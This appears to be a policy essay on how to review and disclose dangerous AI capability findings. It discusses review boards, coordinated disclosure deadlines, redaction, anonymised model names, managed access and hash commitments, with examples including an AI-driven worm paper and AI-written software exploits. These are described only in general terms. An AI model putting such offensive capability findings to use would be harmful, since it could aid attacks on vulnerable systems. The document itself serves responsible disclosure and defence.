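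Anthropic says it requires approval of new evaluators' work because they are still learning how its models operate and establishing a working relationship. This has little to do with misuse, which may be a good reason to check a report on biological weapons before publication. The requirement also gives the company the most control over new evaluators, who may find it hardest to resist, since an evaluator hoping for more access has a reason not to annoy the company.

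OpenAI's handling of a report on the July break-in at Hugging Face falls between redaction and changing a conclusion. OpenAI altered the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters. The researchers said that the main conclusions had not changed, and their statement deserves weight because they would know. But emphasis can affect what readers take from a report. A router report that opens with the model's 12 successes would alarm more people than one that opens with its 28 failures, although both would be accurate.

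### Reasons, appeals, boards and dissent

Requiring written reasons would be the least burdensome safeguard. A reviewer who wants to overrule the authors could be required to state which part of their assessment is wrong, what evidence contradicts it, and what minimum change would solve the problem. Reviewers can be frank here because the authors already know the dangerous material. The exception is secret intelligence about attackers, which a reviewer might be able to share only with someone who has a security clearance. A dishonest reviewer could still invent a respectable reason, but an instruction to "strike a positive tone" would be hard to defend in writing as a way to prevent misuse.

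Appeals and boards change how often mistakes occur. The table assumes that the authors want to publish, that each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, and that their errors are independent.

| Procedure | Chance of blocking a paper worth publishing | Chance of publishing one that does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Each of five reviewers has a veto | 41% | 0.001% |
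| One reviewer decides, and the authors can appeal to another | 1% | 19% |
| A majority of five reviewers decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |

An appeal protects authors well, but it nearly doubles the chance of publishing something harmful, because authors appeal only against refusals. That increase may be acceptable for the router's name but would be reckless for a pathogen recipe, where five vetoes might be justified even though they block more harmless work. The majority vote does well in both columns of the table, but only because the table assumes that reviewers' errors are independent.

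Authors can already appeal in a different kind of case. In May 2026 arXiv, the website where many AI researchers post their papers, announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. Before any penalty, a moderator has to flag the problem and a section chair has to confirm the evidence independently, and the author can then appeal (ETV Bharat, 2026). This procedure would be harder to copy for dangerous findings, because a prediction of misuse is harder to check than whether a cited paper exists.

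A board needs independent members, because five employees who report to the same executive may share a bias that voting won't remove. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A board that a company appoints would have the same weakness. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent assessments, RBC-Ukraine reports. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September provides for independent checks but lacks clear instructions for carrying them out.

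A board should also include people who don't do this kind of research. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people cannot take a risky step because they once judged it a bad idea and never developed the ability. A vote that excludes them favours those who thought it was worthwhile. A security researcher who considered router attacks too dangerous to test would not have helped write the router report, but might be very useful on the board that reviews it, as might someone who runs a waterworks.

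Authors could also have a right to state their disagreement. METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. A similar right for other authors should also cover the paper's wording, so that reviewers can't attribute to them a conclusion they don't hold. A reviewer who thinks the authors have exaggerated a danger can publish a comment beside the paper.

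This works less well when the reviewer refuses the whole paper. If the evaluator announced that someone had suppressed a report about routers, attackers would learn where to look. A confidential objection to the funder or an independent board would be safer. Employees would also need protection from being fired for objecting. The open letter calls for protection from retaliation by AI companies, but its proposal is for outside auditors, who don't depend on those companies for a salary.

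## Delay, redaction and restricted access in place of refusal

Authors are more likely to accept a request to wait for a patch than a refusal to publish. A reviewer who is worried about one part of a finding can often address that worry by asking for a delay, a cut or a limit on who sees the sensitive material.

### The least restrictive measure

A sensible principle is that a reviewer should choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger. American courts apply a similar test to laws that restrict speech because of its content. For a finding, it has four steps:

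1. Identify the part that someone could misuse, and what it would help them do.
2. List the measures that might prevent this, starting with the mildest.
3. Choose the first one that works.
4. State what will end the restriction.

The transcripts are the main danger in the router report. Asking readers to use them responsibly would be a mild measure, but it would not protect the routers. Withholding the transcripts until the manufacturer issues a patch would protect the routers about as well as refusing the whole report, so refusal fails the test.

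The principle is hard to apply. No measure removes all the danger, so reviewers must decide how much is acceptable or they will end up refusing everything. They also can't always tell which measure is less restrictive. Suppose the choice is between publishing the router report today without the transcripts and publishing all of it in three months. A waterworks manager would want the partial report because she would get the warning now. A researcher who wants to check the method would rather wait for the full report, as most of the flu experts in Geneva did. Often the best answer is to publish part of the report now and the rest later, which means choosing a measure for each part.

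### Private notice with a deadline

Security researchers have long handled software flaws through coordinated disclosure. As Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes it, the researcher reports the flaw privately to the manufacturer, or to a coordinator such as a national computer-emergency team, which passes the report on. The manufacturer can then diagnose the flaw and offer a tested fix before anyone publishes the details. By convention, it has 90 days to do so. If it releases a patch sooner, researchers wait about 45 days after the release before publishing, to give users time to install it, according to Anthropic.

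Without a deadline, the manufacturer could suppress the report by never writing a patch. But a patch may not be ready by a fixed date, so researchers usually publish when the patch is released or the deadline passes, whichever comes first, and allow a short extension if the manufacturer is making progress. A delay is also useful only if someone spends the time fixing the problem, and nobody was doing so during DeepMind's six-month embargoes, even though they had an end date.

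Anthropic used coordinated disclosure on an unusual scale in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and they withheld the details of those. They described some of the patched flaws in full, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

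Carlini and colleagues could still show how much better Mythos Preview was than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, by giving both models a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already patched. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Testing on patched flaws lets an evaluator publish an alarming result without endangering anyone who keeps their software up to date. The evidence can be weaker, though, because the model may have read about an old flaw during training. In a similar test on Linux flaws, Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published guides to exploiting them.

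The harder problem is that manufacturers and volunteers cannot write patches as fast as AI models find flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports were presumably too recent to have led to patches. But if maintainers are overwhelmed, a deadline won't hurry them much, and publishing when it passes will expose their users.

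Anthropic nevertheless plans to shorten its deadlines. According to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to share details after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days if it isn't, instead of 90. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the target is seven days. After a patch, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before it publishes the full technical details. It also says it will limit the number of reports it sends to what maintainers can handle.

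Applying the head-start formula to the router gives one reason for shorter deadlines. On the earlier assumptions (two months for a patch, a year for attackers), cutting the delay from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance that the delay works from about 70% to 37%. But if AI models cut the attackers' time to two months, the chance is about 47% with a 90-day delay and 31% with a 30-day delay, so the extra 60 days raise it by only about half as much. The formula also leaves out the main purpose of a deadline, to make the manufacturer work faster.

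A deadline also loses force if the organisation that set it keeps making exceptions. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, checked Anthropic's public list of findings about three weeks after it opened. Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past the 90-day mark, and 168 more were due to reach it within a month. He also complained that the policy promised details as soon as a patch came out in one place and 45 days later in another. Garrity's employer sells information about software flaws, so it has an interest in seeing them published, but anyone could check his count. Anthropic did fix at least one omission, since by November its site included a FreeBSD flaw that Garrity had looked for and not found.

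### Cutting operational detail

Private notice works badly when there is no single flaw to fix. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), describes a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that uses an AI model to work out how to attack each one. No patch would stop it, because it can try another attack. The researchers relied mainly on redaction when they released the paper that June.

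Researchers who demonstrated an AI-driven worm cut parts of the method from their paper, including how they organised the model's reasoning and which tools they gave it. They also cut details that readers didn't need, such as the names of machines in the experiments. They kept the results and the general design, and plan to release their test network so that others can try out defences on it. Before each cut, they considered whether other researchers would still understand the threat. They had less to redact because they hadn't made the worm any better at hiding than the demonstration required.

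Before releasing the paper, the team sought advice from several offices at their university and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. Guan and colleagues say these conversations influenced how they contained the worm, who would get access to it and what they published. They still judged for themselves that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. This is a good way for authors to use a government's knowledge of attackers without giving it a veto.

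Even careful redaction makes a paper's results harder to check. Readers of the worm paper can't run the worm to see how much of its success came from the AI model and how much from the tools around it. Defenders need to know this to decide whether to worry about the next model or about someone copying the tools. The team is working with the university on a process for vetted researchers to request the code, but released the paper before that process was ready. The plan to redact the H5N1 papers failed partly because nobody had set up such a process.

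A redacted report can also still contain useful hints. Someone who reads the general design of a worm and knows that it worked will waste less time on designs that don't. A patch can be a hint too, because it shows which lines of code the manufacturer changed. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview wrote working exploits without human help, given only a flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change. If a reviewer cuts the transcripts from the router report but leaves in the router's name, an attacker with a strong enough model may be able to write an exploit without the transcripts once the patch is out.

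A reviewer can test a redaction before relying on it by giving the redacted version to a specialist or a coding agent that has not seen the original and asking them to fill in the gaps. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a similar study, which tested whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If a tester could reconstruct the router's attack commands in an afternoon, cutting them would barely delay attackers and would inconvenience honest readers.

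### Anonymised models

Sometimes a reviewer wants to withhold the model's name. In May 2024 AISI (2024) published test results for five models from major laboratories under the names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, simple tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Two could complete short software tasks on their own. The models were publicly available, according to AISI's *Our fourth progress report*, but Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models they were or whether AISI had the latest versions.

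The colour code names can't have done much to prevent misuse. An attacker who read that simple tricks worked on all five models could try them on whichever well-known model he already used. Anonymity spared the companies a public ranking, which may have helped a young institute that wanted their cooperation. But it was worse for customers, because a business choosing between two of the models couldn't tell which had done better.

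By 2026 AISI was naming models in its reports on cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covered Anthropic's new model in April. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the report named the model, customers and defenders could see that a product some companies were already using had become more capable.

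AISI's openness about individual models has varied. In late 2024, it named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in reports with its American counterpart. A year later, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined results from many models and said it was not meant to compare particular models or developers. The report also left out details of high-risk test tasks to prevent misuse, which is a much better use of redaction than hiding a model's name.

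Anonymity makes more sense when one model has a specific weakness that its developer hasn't fixed, because naming the model would show attackers which product to choose. The evaluator could call it "one of four leading chatbots" until the fix is ready, then name it.

### Managed access

Managed access suits material that some people need and others shouldn't have. An applicant explains who they are and what they want the material for, and someone checks this. The applicant then signs an agreement about storing and sharing the material, and receives only the part they need.

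The best example in AI research so far is *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in 2025. Companies that make DNA to order screen customers' orders so that nobody can simply buy the gene for a dangerous protein. This safeguard is important because synthesis is the step that turns a digital design into something physical, as *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* explains. For the *Science* paper, researchers used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins so that the genetic sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins might still work. Thousands of the redesigned sequences got through the screening software. The researchers then worked with others in the field to improve the software and deploy the new version.

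The public paper reported the problem, the main results and the fix. Researchers who want the sensitive data or code apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit that vets them. It sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, and approved researchers must sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. The arrangement also allows material to be made public if it stops being dangerous.

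This case was easier than most because the people who most needed the sensitive data, the makers and users of screening software, are few and easy to identify. They had also received the fix before the paper came out. A finding about a model that anyone can download has no such small, easily identified group of defenders.

Vetting tends to favour insiders, because a large company or a famous university is easier to check than a freelance programmer. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 large organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan, access to Mythos Preview, according to Quartz (2026). The organisations used the model to find flaws in important software. The programme restricted their findings as well as access to the model. Partners at first had to keep findings within the programme or report them to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners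 can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Later they could tell maintainers of open-source software, the press and the public, subject to the usual rules on disclosure.

An Anthropic spokeswoman said the partners had asked for the confidentiality terms, Tech Brew reported. A bank has an obvious reason to keep flaws in its software secret, but hundreds of smaller firms that had no say in the terms may run the same software. To limit this bias toward large organizations, the operator of a managed-access scheme could publish its criteria, answer applicants within a fixed time and report how many it rejected. It could also accept a reference from a professional body instead of one from a well-known employer, which would help a freelance security tester or an engineer at a small waterworks.

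Admitting more people helps more defenders but makes a leak more likely. If each of 50 organisations independently has a 1% chance of leaking the material in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Microsoft has long run a vetted programme that gives security companies information about flaws in its products. In August 2025, after attackers broke into dozens of government agencies and companies through SharePoint, Microsoft limited Chinese companies' access, according to *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China. The restriction does not prove that any member leaked anything, but because it applies by country, the customers of an honest Chinese security firm may now get protection later than other people.

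### Proving what was known without publishing it

Withholding evidence makes a claim hard to check, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged about their own. Their partial remedy was a cryptographic commitment, which works like this:

1. The author runs the sensitive document through a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters.
2. The author publishes the string, but not the document.
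3. When the danger has passed, the author publishes the document.
4. Anyone can run the same function on it and see whether the strings match.

Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string, or find a different document that produces the same string. A match therefore proves that the author had this exact document when the string appeared. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the documents behind their strings within 135 days of reporting each flaw. Anthropic later set up a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by November 2026.

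Until the files behind a commitment are published, readers know only that something exists. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files could be empty. Even if a published document matches its string, it may be inaccurate. Outside experts who have seen the evidence can help check its accuracy. Security firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 Anthropic findings they reviewed, or about 94%, although they did so as Anthropic's partners.

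An author could also cheat by committing to several contradictory documents and revealing only the one that turned out to be right. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder because Anthropic never deletes an entry, even a withdrawn one, according to *About this dashboard* (2026). Counting the entries would still mislead, since Anthropic found that many of its findings were duplicates and lowered its totals.

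If the router evaluator published a hash of only the router's name, anyone could hash the names of all the industrial routers on the market and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the document before hashing it prevents this.

Commitments could also make reviewers accountable. A reviewer who asks for a passage to be cut could agree to let the authors publish its hash. If the passage is published years later, readers can use the hash to confirm that it is the one the reviewer objected to, and judge whether it was dangerous.

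### The router report on the first day

With these measures, the evaluator could publish most of the router report immediately. The table covers a case in which the manufacturer has just received private notice and has 90 days to write a patch.

| Part | First day | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and name of the AI model | Publish | Nothing left to release |
| Task description | Publish, but call the target "a common industrial router" | Add the identifying details when the router is named |
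| Name of the router | Tell the manufacturer, the national cyber agency and any operators the evaluator can reach | Publish with the patch, or after 90 days |
| Prompts | Publish those that don't point to the router or its flaws | Publish the rest with the patch |
| Tooling | Give to vetted testers | Publish if similar tools are already public |
| Transcripts | Send to the manufacturer and publish a hash | Publish 30 days after the patch |

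The public version could also give the date of the notice and the deadline, and advise owners to disconnect any router that doesn't need to be on the internet. A waterworks manager still wouldn't know whether her router was the vulnerable type. The cyber agency could tell her privately if it keeps a list of operators. The plan's main drawback is that she would otherwise have to wait for the name to be published.

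If there is no patch by the 90-day deadline, the evaluator could name the router then but withhold the commands in the transcripts for longer. Naming the router would let owners disconnect or replace it, while publishing the commands would help almost nobody except attackers.

There is no reason to anonymise the AI model, since it is public and other evaluators need its name to check the result.

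### Checks on redaction

Most authors who withhold material don't say why. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, since revised to include papers up to June 2026) surveyed 54 papers that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Half released their code or attack prompts. Of the 27 that released neither, only four cited security reasons for withholding the code or limiting access to it. The other 23 didn't mention whether the code was available. Their authors may have been cautious, but they may equally have had commercial plans or simply not have tidied the code for release.

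Among the papers that released code or prompts, 19 acknowledged that their work could do harm as well as good, compared with 12 among those that released neither, so withholding was not a sign that authors had thought about misuse. The survey covers tools built for attack and leaves out pure tests of what models can do, so the figures for dangerous-capability findings could differ. It also records only what the papers reported, and some authors may have taken precautions without mentioning them.

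Happe and Cito list six security conferences that had ethics requirements in 2026 and reserved the right to reject papers that ignored them. One of these, USENIX Security, expects authors to describe how they have reduced the risks or to list the risks that remain. Happe and Cito fear that authors will treat such rules as paperwork, and want conferences to ask explicitly under what conditions authors will release their code. Authors who withhold their code would then also have to explain why.

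SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a report on each new model, and the largest developers to publish a safety framework as well. A company may redact these documents only as far as necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions in the published version as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

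That list does not include embarrassment or diplomatic harm, although a company could try to present diplomatic harm as a threat to national security. "Trade secrets" is the easiest ground to apply too broadly, because it could cover almost any detail of how a company builds or tests a model. Keeping the full text for five years discourages this, since an investigator could later compare it with the published version. But the law governs only the documents it requires companies to publish, so an employer could still cut material from a researcher's paper for any reason.

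Contracts with outside evaluators, such as OpenAI's with Apollo and Anthropic's with METR, fill part of this gap by limiting what a developer may remove. Under SB 53, readers see only the company's own description of what it removed, but METR has seen the removed material and has the right to question redactions in public. It could say that a cut was unjustified, or that it changed the meaning of a conclusion, without revealing the material.
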